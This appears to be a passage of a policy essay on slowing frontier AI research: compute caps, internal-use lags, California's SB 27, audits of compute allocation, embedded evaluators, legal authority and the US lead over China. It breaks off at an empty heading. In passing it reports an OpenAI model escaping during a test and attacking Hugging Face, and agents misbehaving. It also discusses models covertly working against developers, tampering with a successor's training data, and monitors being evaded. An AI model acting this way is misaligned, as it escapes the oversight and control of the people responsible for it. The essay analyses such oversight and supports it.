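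A fixed cap lowers the level of research compute but not its long-run growth rate. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. If that is right, progress would slow sharply when the cap took effect and later return to its old rate, unless the government kept tightening the cap. The model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster without needing more chips. Supporters of a cap worry about something close to that, so the model may be least reliable in the period they care about most.

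Better algorithms can also make up for missing compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations found in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and was sceptical of relying on compute caps alone. A frontier company limited to 15 per cent of its chips would still have far more compute than many useful experiments need. However, Barnett found that the compute required for the more compute-intensive innovations doubles every year, and a cap would presumably hold those back the most.

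Safety research could perhaps get its extra compute from customers instead of from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that wants to minimise the risk of catastrophe but limits how much service customers lose and how long any capability is delayed. If full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance to 51 per cent in this model. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered it by less than one percentage point more.

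This is some evidence against a cap, but the model considers only limited delays, and many supporters of a cap want a long one. The percentages also depend on assumptions about how effective safety research is, which nobody has measured. Even with the extra safety work, the estimated remaining risk is about one in two.

### Making companies wait to use their own models

An internal-use lag delays a company's own use of a new model but, unlike a cap, does not limit how much research the company does. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes one of the more precise designs. Companies regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. Under the proposal, staff could use a checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days after the company had filed the checkpoint's hash with an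 auditor. The hash, a short code computed from the model's weights, would let the auditor confirm later that the company deployed the same model it tested.

The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that short tests miss, such as in how they behave on long tasks or in large groups. The company could keep training the checkpoint during the wait. annawang argues that if the rule also stopped training, companies would save fewer checkpoints for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate and cause a sudden jump in capability later. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to fight a model that was already causing damage.

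A lag and a release delay of the same length affect the next model very differently. Suppose a company finishes training model A on day 0 and starts the research for its successor, B. That research would take 180 days with the model the company already uses, and A would double the speed of the work. For simplicity, assume that training B takes no extra time and that the company releases each model as soon as the rules allow.

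| Day | No rule | 90-day release delay | 90-day internal-use lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff and the public start using A | Staff start using A for research; the public waits | The public starts using A; researchers stay with the older model |
| 90 | B is ready; the public gets it | B is ready; the public gets A | Half the research for B is done; researchers switch to A |
| 135 | | | B is ready; the public gets it |
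| 180 | | The public gets B | |

The release delay does nothing to slow B. By the time the public can use A, the company already has a better model. *Beware delaying public deployment* accordingly warns against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal use. The lag postpones B by 45 days, half the length of the wait, because research continues with the older model. In general, a lag of *L* days postpones the next model by

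*L* × (1 − 1/*s*) days,

where *s* is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one, provided the research takes at least *L* days at the old speed. If the new model makes research only 1.2 times as fast, a 90-day lag costs 15 days. This is probably closer to the present situation. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports. If all of that help together has less than doubled the pace, one new model is unlikely to do so by itself. The lag would have a larger effect if later models made a bigger difference to research.

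The best-known proposal for a lag came from Anthropic's chief executive in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30. Amodei (2026) wants legislation with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable." Under the proposal, a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would be barred from helping to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

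The word "significantly" could become a loophole, because a company might use a series of slightly better models, each too similar to the last to trigger the wait. The design by annawang addresses this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so small improvements add up.

Two groups of forecasters have estimated the effect of Amodei's proposal. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, looked at earlier milestones and estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland generously assumed that the rule would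 start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they do not independently confirm each other.

The delay can exceed 60 days because the wait applies to each new model in turn, but it is still much shorter than the sum of the waits because research continues during each one. If reaching superintelligence took six more generations of models, the waits would add up to almost a year. In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that pacing would give "an extra year or two". On these estimates, a 60-day wait for each model would delay superintelligence by about four months.

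Anthropic itself adopted a shorter wait, which it calls an experiment. The company will not apply a new frontier model to capability research "for the first 14 days after training" (quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Gould and Bostock estimate that such a wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days if it applied throughout. Lifland calls the step "non-negligible", partly because it lets a company practise the method. Häggström finds it hopelessly inadequate and thinks the company should stop altogether.

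Anthropic also postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is somewhat too low. Other research continued, so the main benefit was probably the security work.

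Some writers want to combine the lag with a duty to release. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would forbid a company to use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Without such a rule, Patel expects companies to stop releasing anything close to their best models (*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, 2026). Releasing a model takes a lot of work on filters, products and legal questions, none of which helps build the next one. The rule would give a company in a hurry a reason to do that work quickly.

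One objection to Patel's rule is that some models may be too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a company which cannot control a model well enough for the public certainly should not let it build the next one. This is convincing if the danger comes from the model itself, since monitors that miss a user building a biological weapon may also miss a model tampering with its successor's training data. The reply is less convincing when the danger comes from users, because a model that could help terrorists may be fairly safe with a few hundred vetted engineers, and Patel's rule would push the company to give it to everyone. Patel would let companies take time to build safeguards before release, and thinks it might be sensible for public versions to refuse frontier AI research so that foreign rivals could not use them for it.

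In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Brinton would likewise let companies use only publicly released models for internal research. Brinton calculated from METR's data on Anthropic that, between late February and late September 2026, the company's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one on a capability index. Including the period when Fable 5 was offline raises the average gap to 5.4 points.

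None of these lags would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the designs let a company test a new model during the wait, and OpenAI's model escaped during a test. Longer testing may create more chances for such an escape unless the rule also sets standards for the test environment. A lag is better suited to preventing a company from using a flawed model in its research for months before anyone has examined it.

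### Caps, lags and freezes compared

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has made the case for blocking internal use instead of moving compute. According to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a reply posted on November 24, he advocates this mainly as part of a regime based on risk assessments, in which a company could use a model internally only after an assessment had found the risk acceptable. The rule is attractive because it acts on the particular model that may be dangerous. A compute cap slows safe and dangerous research alike, and a company within its cap could still hand its research to a model that nobody understood.

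Amodei's outline for legislation is similar. It would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or deploys one internally, and would let the government block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports that power but sees more promise in compute caps, and expects the judgement calls about risk to be contested because the science of risk assessment is still poor. Whether to rely on risk assessments or compute caps is the main disagreement between the two camps. An auditor can check a cap by counting and classifying chip-hours, which is difficult but mostly bookkeeping, whereas blocking a dangerous model requires someone to judge how dangerous it is, and a company under commercial pressure will dispute that judgement.

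The November post sets risk assessment aside and compares caps with two simpler rules. Under a lag, a company may do AI research only with models that are at least a given number of months old, or with newer ones that are no more capable. Under a freeze, it may not use any model above a fixed level of capability for AI research. A lag lets the permitted model improve over time, some months behind the best one, while a freeze holds it at the same level, so the gap to the best model keeps growing until the government raises the limit.

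The post rates caps about as good as lags and freezes or slightly better, and argues that the difference is so small that campaigners should push for whichever is more feasible. If politics were no obstacle, it would favor combining them. A cap slows research immediately, because experiments need chips whether people or AI systems run them. A lag only removes the advantage of the newest models, which is modest while people still do much of the research but could become very large once AI does nearly all of it. A lag also gives people more time before a model becomes capable of sabotaging AI research or training its successor to serve its own aims, as AI Futures Project had pointed out in August.

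A rule can also apply a lag to internal use alone or to customers as well. If the lag covers only internal use, the public keeps access to new models and can find their faults. But outside companies can then do AI research with a model that its own developer is not yet allowed to use for that purpose. Covering customers too would close this gap but preserve the secrecy that Patel and Brinton want to end.

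### California's SB 27

On December 8, 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would apply both a cap and a lag from April 1, 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe the bill's terms and think it could, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so of time. They are not neutral, since they have advised one of the bill's sponsors, the Secure AI Project, but much of their analysis is about the bill's weaknesses.

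The bill targets "very large frontier developers", defined as companies that have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations and have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past twelve months, counting compute and pay. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the withdrawn federal control on model weights.

The bill would cap the percentage of its compute that such a developer could use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents, but it does not yet give the figure. With a 50 per cent cap, the company in Larsen and Dean's example would lose about a fifth of its research compute. If its total compute grew 2.2-fold a year, it would regain that amount in under four months. With a 15 per cent cap, it would need almost two years, as calculated above.

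The lag also has no set length yet. It would start when a developer last changed a frontier model's weights. Until it ended, the developer could train the model further, evaluate it, offer it to customers or use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate frontier research or use its output to materially improve the developer's frontier models. Starting the lag at the last change helps with the problem of constant retraining that Kwon and Casper raised. Under SB 27, each retrained version would have a new lag, although staff could keep using an older copy whose lag had ended.

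From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways or require developers to use a minimum amount of compute for safety. Developers would also have to publish reports on their models' capabilities and how they divide their compute, along with surveys of how much AI speeds up their employees' work. Independent checks of those reports would not begin until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap.

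Lifland and colleagues worry most about the exemption for smaller models. The cap and the lag cover only models above 10²⁵ operations, so a company could move its research to models just below that threshold. Training methods have probably improved so much that a new model below the threshold can outperform the older, larger models that a lag of several months would permit. In that case, the lag would hardly slow the company down. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

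They also see ways around the rest of the bill. The bill lets developers choose how to count their operations, so one with many kinds of chips could pick the method and assign jobs to make its research share look small. A developer might escape the cap altogether by spending less than $1 billion on models above the threshold. Startups could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without a lag or a cap, and the results could reach the developer.

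The penalties may be too weak to deter this. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, by seeking a court order or fines. A fine could reach $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation and each day. The bill doesn't specify that percentage either, and $1 million a day is little to a company that spends billions on research.

Lifland and colleagues fear that even a bill without these gaps would come too late. One member of their group thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to do the work of the best human AI researchers by May 2027, and the others' median dates are later that year. If the earliest forecast is right, the cap and the lag would take effect only a month or two before the event they are supposed to delay.

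## Checking and enforcing limits inside companies

Under SB 27, independent checks would begin eighteen months after the cap, so until then California would have to trust each company's own account of how it uses its chips. The most detailed plan for checking such accounts is the verified compute allocation disclosure, which Larsen and Dean proposed as the basis for their cap on research compute.

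### From job logs to a published disclosure

The company starts by logging every job that runs on its chips. One entry in Larsen and Dean's sample log is a training job of 96,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, and it lists the employee who owns the job, the script and the dataset. An entry for customer use lists the account, the model, the number of tokens (fragments of text a model reads and writes) and whether the company will train on the exchange. Research entries also link to any jobs or AI agents the work started, and to the agent that started it. Because agents can launch jobs themselves, an auditor needs these links to trace a training run back to a person.

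Under some customer contracts, the company keeps no copy of the customer's requests. An auditor can count the chip-hours those requests used, but nobody can read the requests later to confirm what they were for.

The company then converts hours on different chips into one unit, and the choice of conversion ratio can greatly change the result. Suppose a company does its research on B200s and serves customers on an equal number of older H100s, all running around the clock. If it counts every chip equally, research takes half its compute. By total processing performance, the measure in the US export rules, a B200 is worth about 2.3 H100s, so research takes about 70 per cent. That measure ignores memory speed, so a different ratio may be fairer for the chips that serve customers. Larsen and Dean would require companies to publish the ratios they use.

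AI classifiers and human reviewers next sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle, including spare machines, machines that are down and new racks that are not yet in use. Without that estimate, a company could hide research in the gap between the chips it has and the hours it logs. The sample disclosure looks like this:

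| Use of compute | Before reallocation | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer service that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer service appears twice because a company can train its next model on its conversations with customers. Larsen and Dean count the part that provides training data towards capabilities, which brings the capability total to 66 per cent before reallocation and 20 per cent after.

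The company would publish these shares perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 of its non-capability projects, which it would pick at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a fraction *p* of the compute in that category really goes to capability research, the chance that at least one mislabelled project appears among *n* descriptions is

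1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 30 descriptions, the chance that at least one covers mislabelled compute is 96 per cent if a tenth of the category's compute is mislabelled and 45 per cent if a fiftieth is. Over three months of disclosures, the latter rises to about 97 per cent. However, the company writes the descriptions and could make a capability project sound like safety work.

An outside auditor then checks the disclosure. Larsen and Dean concede that this basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent despite that motive. This figure is an estimate, not the result of a trial audit. They also say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail of the plan.

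Whether a 6 per cent error is acceptable depends on the cap. If it means 6 percentage points of total compute, a company under a 15 per cent cap could be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the rule allows. Under a 50 per cent cap, the same error would add only about an eighth. Stricter caps, which would slow AI more, therefore need more accurate audits.

Penalties for false reports could partly make up for the audit's weakness. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies first include the disclosure in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and later in their financial disclosures, where false statements carry real liability. They expect boards and chief executives to check the figures more carefully if they could be liable for errors. Liability would not stop an executive willing to lie, or employees who hid a project from their managers.

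Anthropic has published some of this information voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and says that outside evaluators will monitor such figures. But the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute among the subjects that are too commercially sensitive to share fully with the public. Companies may find it easier to publish percentages, which reveal less than totals, but an auditor needs the totals to notice missing chips.

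### Why a lag needs the same records

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that checking an internal-use lag takes much the same records as checking a cap, though the lag may seem easier because the auditor mainly has to know which model the researchers are using. The auditor must confirm that no internal job runs a restricted model, which takes a full list of jobs and a way to tell internal ones from customers' requests. The auditor must also check that the company is not getting AI research done through its own public product or another developer's model. The records have to cover every chip, because a restricted model could run on chips the auditor does not know about.

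Lifland makes the same argument about safety requirements. A company could monitor its models properly on the chips an auditor can see and switch the monitoring off elsewhere. Lifland thinks nearly every proposal short of turning the chips off needs verified records of compute.

This is convincing for the job log and the chip inventory, but less so for the published percentages. An auditor enforcing a lag needs to know what a particular model was doing, not what share of all compute went to research. Lifland accepts that public disclosure is less essential than verification. A government that chose a lag could therefore keep the records confidential, which companies would probably find easier to accept.

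### Where safety research ends

A cap would tempt companies to relabel capability research as safety research, and some methods are both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. The method grew largely out of safety research and later made chatbots much more useful. Testing can also serve both purposes. A company could use the hacking exercises in ExploitGym to measure how dangerous a model is, or to train the model to hack better.

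Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three tests for a definition. Limiting the activities it covers should slow AI substantially, the limit should still work if companies redescribe their work to avoid it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would pass all three tests, but Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies spend the remaining compute on safety and on serving customers, whose access spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do.

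In doubtful cases, they would rather count a harmless project as capability research than miss a harmful one. They would also pay little attention to jobs that use little compute. This is reasonable for the accounts because small jobs barely change the total, but a company could still make progress through many small experiments.

Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work, the one for narrow product development, or both if auditors find it too hard to tell exempt work from capped work. Dropping the safety exemption would make cheating harder but would put every safety project under the cap.

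### The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outside evaluators already work inside AI companies, though at the companies' invitation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same.

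Anthropic began working with METR in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require certain sensitive findings to be redacted. Anthropic is also working with the evaluator SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research suggests what evaluators can achieve with inside access. They had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR takes no payment for its work, although companies give it access to models and free use of them.

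METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can tell roughly where the gaps are, but they cannot check much of the reasoning.

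OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names four assessors. The table draws on descriptions by OpenAI and the assessors, several of which are quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
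| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only internally |

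Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

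Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model but will report publicly only on released ones. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

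Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors may ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). The company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026)). That is reasonable for security flaws, but it could also delay news that the company had broken a promise.

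These assessments may well find dangerous behaviour, but none of the four at OpenAI is designed to check how much compute goes to research or how soon staff use a new model for research. OpenAI could exceed a research cap without any of the assessors noticing. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models also covers the models that a limit on internal development is meant to govern.

The comparison with banking also makes the present arrangements look stronger than they are. Bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and regulators can order the bank to change what it does, but evaluators at AI companies have neither power. They put pressure on a company mainly by publishing, so redactions weaken them more than they would weaken a bank examiner.

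### What existing law allows

No federal statute clearly gives the government authority to impose a cap. Export law has come closest in practice, since the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered Anthropic's foreign employees. But export law regulates the transfer of technology to foreigners, so a company could keep training models with American staff.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president give defence orders priority and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Act to make companies report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This precedent somewhat supports compulsory reports on compute, provided Congress keeps renewing the relevant powers. It supports a cap much less, because Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for national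 defence, not to limit companies' research. A president could instead try to reserve chips for defence work, but would have to link the allocation to a defence need.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions during a declared emergency, but only if the threat comes largely from abroad and the transactions involve foreign interests. An American company that trains a model in the United States for its own use hardly meets these conditions.

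Courts may also be reluctant to interpret an old statute as authorising a cap. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic and political significance. A limit on research at some of the country's most valuable companies would probably count as such a decision, although how far this principle restrains national security powers is unsettled. AI Futures Project's belief that the government could already require pacing therefore seems optimistic, at least for a rule that has to survive a lawsuit. A rule that only has to work for a few weeks could do so before a court decides on it, as Anthropic's compliance within hours in June showed.

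A lasting federal system would need a new law to set the cap, give inspectors a right of entry and punish false records. IFP asks Congress for much less, mainly transparency about automated AI research, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It also asks for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the federal testing centre, and wants government and industry to form a consortium to develop verification technology, including a fully verifiable data centre. Inspectors probably could not rely on the technology soon if such a data centre still has to be designed and built.

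States have moved faster on disclosure. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a law that relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, then empowers public bodies to verify their claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Verification is still weak, since the quarterly summaries go unchecked. Singer and colleagues accept that the state needs a stronger system of evaluation and a response to recursive self-improvement. SB 53 does not authorise a limit on research, so California would need SB 27 or a similar law to impose one.

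### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

Companies could agree among themselves to slow down without a new law, but they would risk violating US antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as one of the clearest violations. A good motive would be a weak defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

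In 1969 the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. A similar agreement among AI companies would slow a dangerous technology instead of a beneficial one, but a court would still see competitors agreeing to do less research.

The companies might defend the agreement as a safety standard, which courts usually judge more leniently, weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. A common test for dangerous behaviour fits that description well, but a promise by every company to cut research to 15 per cent of its compute looks much more like a limit on output. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

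Larsen and Dean hope verified disclosures will let competitors trust a company that says it is slowing down, which might encourage others to follow. But the disclosures could add to the legal risk, because members of a cartel could use a fortnightly report on each company's research to check whether the others are keeping their word. The risk is smaller if a government requires the reports and each company decides its own pace.

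Companies have safer options. Any of them may slow down alone, and they may lobby together for a law that binds them all. The Defense Production Act also offers antitrust protection for government-sponsored voluntary agreements if the attorney general finds that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. The government used this provision during the pandemic in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. An AI agreement would need similar backing from the White House, which has refused antitrust relief.

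### What an inspector has to see

A customs officer can count the chips in a shipment and compare them with a licence without understanding anyone's research, though the officer may be misled about who will finally use the chips, as happened in the smuggling cases. Reviewing a release is technically harder, but the review covers a particular model and usually has a time limit, such as the 30 days in Trump's June order.

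Testing a finished model cannot show everything that happened while the company was building it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning.

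An inspector inside the company has to follow work that changes from day to day. To enforce a cap, they need a list of every chip the company owns or rents, the job log, and the code and data for enough jobs to catch false labels. To enforce a lag, they also need to know which version of a model ran each job and when its weights last changed. In both cases, they need to speak freely with employees, who may know about projects that the records describe badly or leave out.

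Inspectors with all this access would learn much of what competitors most want to know. Companies will want to choose the inspectors and control what they publish, as OpenAI already does in part. A government could instead appoint the inspectors and bind them to secrecy, but the public would then have to trust the government's account of what they found.

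## What slowing the companies would cost

Limits on research would have drawbacks even if inspectors could enforce them perfectly. In the autumn of 2026, opponents pointed to delayed benefits, lost revenue and a smaller lead over China, and some suspected that the limits would benefit the biggest AI companies.

### Delayed benefits and lost revenue

A cap on research compute lets people keep the models they already have but delays better ones. If Larsen and Dean are right that a 15 per cent cap would postpone the intelligence explosion by about a year, any medicine that depends on it would also arrive roughly a year late, and some patients would die waiting. This loss is hard to estimate because nobody knows what the later models would achieve.

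Revenue might not fall at first. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 21 to 52 per cent, so the company could sell about two and a half times as much service if it found buyers. Gan cites estimates that a 1 per cent cut in the price of tokens raises demand by just over 1 per cent in the short run. If the figure is 1.1 per cent, the company would have to cut its prices by more than half to sell that much, and its revenue would grow by only about 9 per cent. Anthropic has told investors that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available, and a company in that position might do better because it could sell some of the extra service at current prices.

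The larger commercial loss would come later, because the company would not yet have built better models to sell. At most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. Gan infers that the company values a unit of compute used for research more than the revenue that unit would earn from customers. If so, it is unlikely to move much compute out of research unless a law requires it to.

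### The American lead in compute

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an October post for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argued that the US could slow down without unacceptable harm to its national security. Parrack assumes that slowing down would improve safety and considers only the effect on national security. American models are a few months ahead of Chinese ones, but the US has about nine times as much AI compute, a lead that Parrack measures in years.

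Such an estimate adds up the chips on each side and weights them by speed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* compared total operations per second in late 2025 and got a ratio of ten to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the US 77 per cent of the total and China 12, or about six to one. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), put the ratio at roughly seven to one. The differences are unsurprising, since nobody has a good count of smuggled chips and rented chips can be counted under either the owner's country or the renter's. If the US owns 90 units of compute and China owns 10, but Chinese companies rent 5 of the American units, the ratio of compute in use is 85 to 15, or less than six to one.

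The gap between individual companies is smaller. Parrack puts a leading American company's compute at about 3.5 times that of its Chinese counterpart and estimates that this makes the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. More chips let a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but some experiments must wait for the results of others. Parrack's numbers fit a rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute (√3.5 ≈ 1.9). Gan assumes the same rule, so their agreement does not confirm it.

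On these figures, an American company could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with 29 per cent of the compute it now uses for research (1 ÷ 3.5), assuming both companies devote the same share of their compute to research. Parrack suggests that American companies could use, say, twice as much compute for research as China does and put the rest into safety and security. By the square-root rule, they would still do research about 1.4 times as fast.

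The proposed caps are stricter than that. In Larsen and Dean's example, the American company now spends 64 per cent of its compute on research. If its Chinese rival spent the same share, the American company would need to spend at least 18 per cent (64 ÷ 3.5) to keep up. A 15 per cent cap would leave it about a tenth slower than its rival, although better models would partly make up for this. Parrack's argument therefore supports a moderate cap more strongly than it supports the cap Larsen and Dean use for their estimate.

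Compute also runs the finished models. With nine times China's compute, the US could deploy about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces, which Parrack thinks would allow several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. Parrack adds that if China put half its compute into research, the US could match that effort and have about 17 times as much compute left for deployment. If China has 1 unit of compute and the US has 9, each spends 0.5 on research, leaving China 0.5 and the US 8.5. This assumes that only one American company matches China's research effort. If four did so separately, the ratio would be 14.

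Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow companies down at all, because haste causes setbacks. OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Avoiding such setbacks could plausibly save as much time as a short wait before internal use would take. But it would offset only a small part of the one-year delay that Larsen and Dean expect from their cap, and a slower company would still have some accidents.

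### How the lead could shrink

Parrack considers three ways in which the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. Pooling matters because the American lead is much larger between countries than between companies. If China's leading developer holds less than 29 per cent of the country's compute, a pooled Chinese project would have more than the leading American company. If the developer held a fifth, for example, pooling would multiply its compute by five and its research speed by about 2.2, slightly more than the American company's 1.9-fold advantage in speed.

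This would be a heavy sacrifice for China, since every pooled chip would stop serving Chinese customers. The US could also pool its own compute, and its nine-to-one advantage in compute would then give it about three times China's research speed. But antitrust law makes it hard for companies to do this on their own, so the national ratio answers the objection only if Washington is prepared to organise a joint project quickly.

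Export controls might also fail while American companies were slowing down. If the leading company's advantage fell from 3.5 times its rival's compute to twice, it would need to spend 32 per cent of its compute on research, instead of 18, to keep up. A cap that had been safe for American competitiveness would then become unsafe.

If the US lost its compute lead, it would probably be through chips that China imported, smuggled or rented, before Chinese factories could catch up. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects the Chinese chipmaker SMIC still to be behind in 2027 and 2028, the years it considers crucial. In Anthropic's published scenario for 2028, Washington leaves loopholes open and Chinese developers quickly catch up with the frontier. Anthropic competes with those developers, but the mechanism is realistic, given that BIS approved nearly 900,000 chips for China within six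 months. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the belief in Washington that the US could "lock in" its advantage in chips and cloud computing. A slowdown that relied on the compute lead would need controls at least as strict as today's throughout.

Finally, the US might accidentally slow down too much and let China pull ahead. One of Parrack's answers is that the US could speed up again. If it fell three months behind and then did research 1.9 times as fast, it would catch up in a little over three months. However, the 1.9 figure assumes that both sides have equally good models, and if China were ahead, its AI researchers would be better. The US would also have to notice that it was behind, which would be difficult if China kept its best models internal. Parrack's other answer is that the US would still have far more AI workers if the two countries' models were equally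 good. That is persuasive for ordinary work and for much of cyber defence. It is weaker if China's models are clearly better, because if a model cannot find a security flaw, running nine copies of it may not help.

How long the US can slow down without losing its lead matters more than whether it can slow down at all. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is nowhere near long enough. The compute lead that Parrack describes may last longer than the lead in models, but not obviously that long. Lifland and Parrack could both be right if the US can slow down for perhaps a year and safety requires several.

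### Whether China would slow down too

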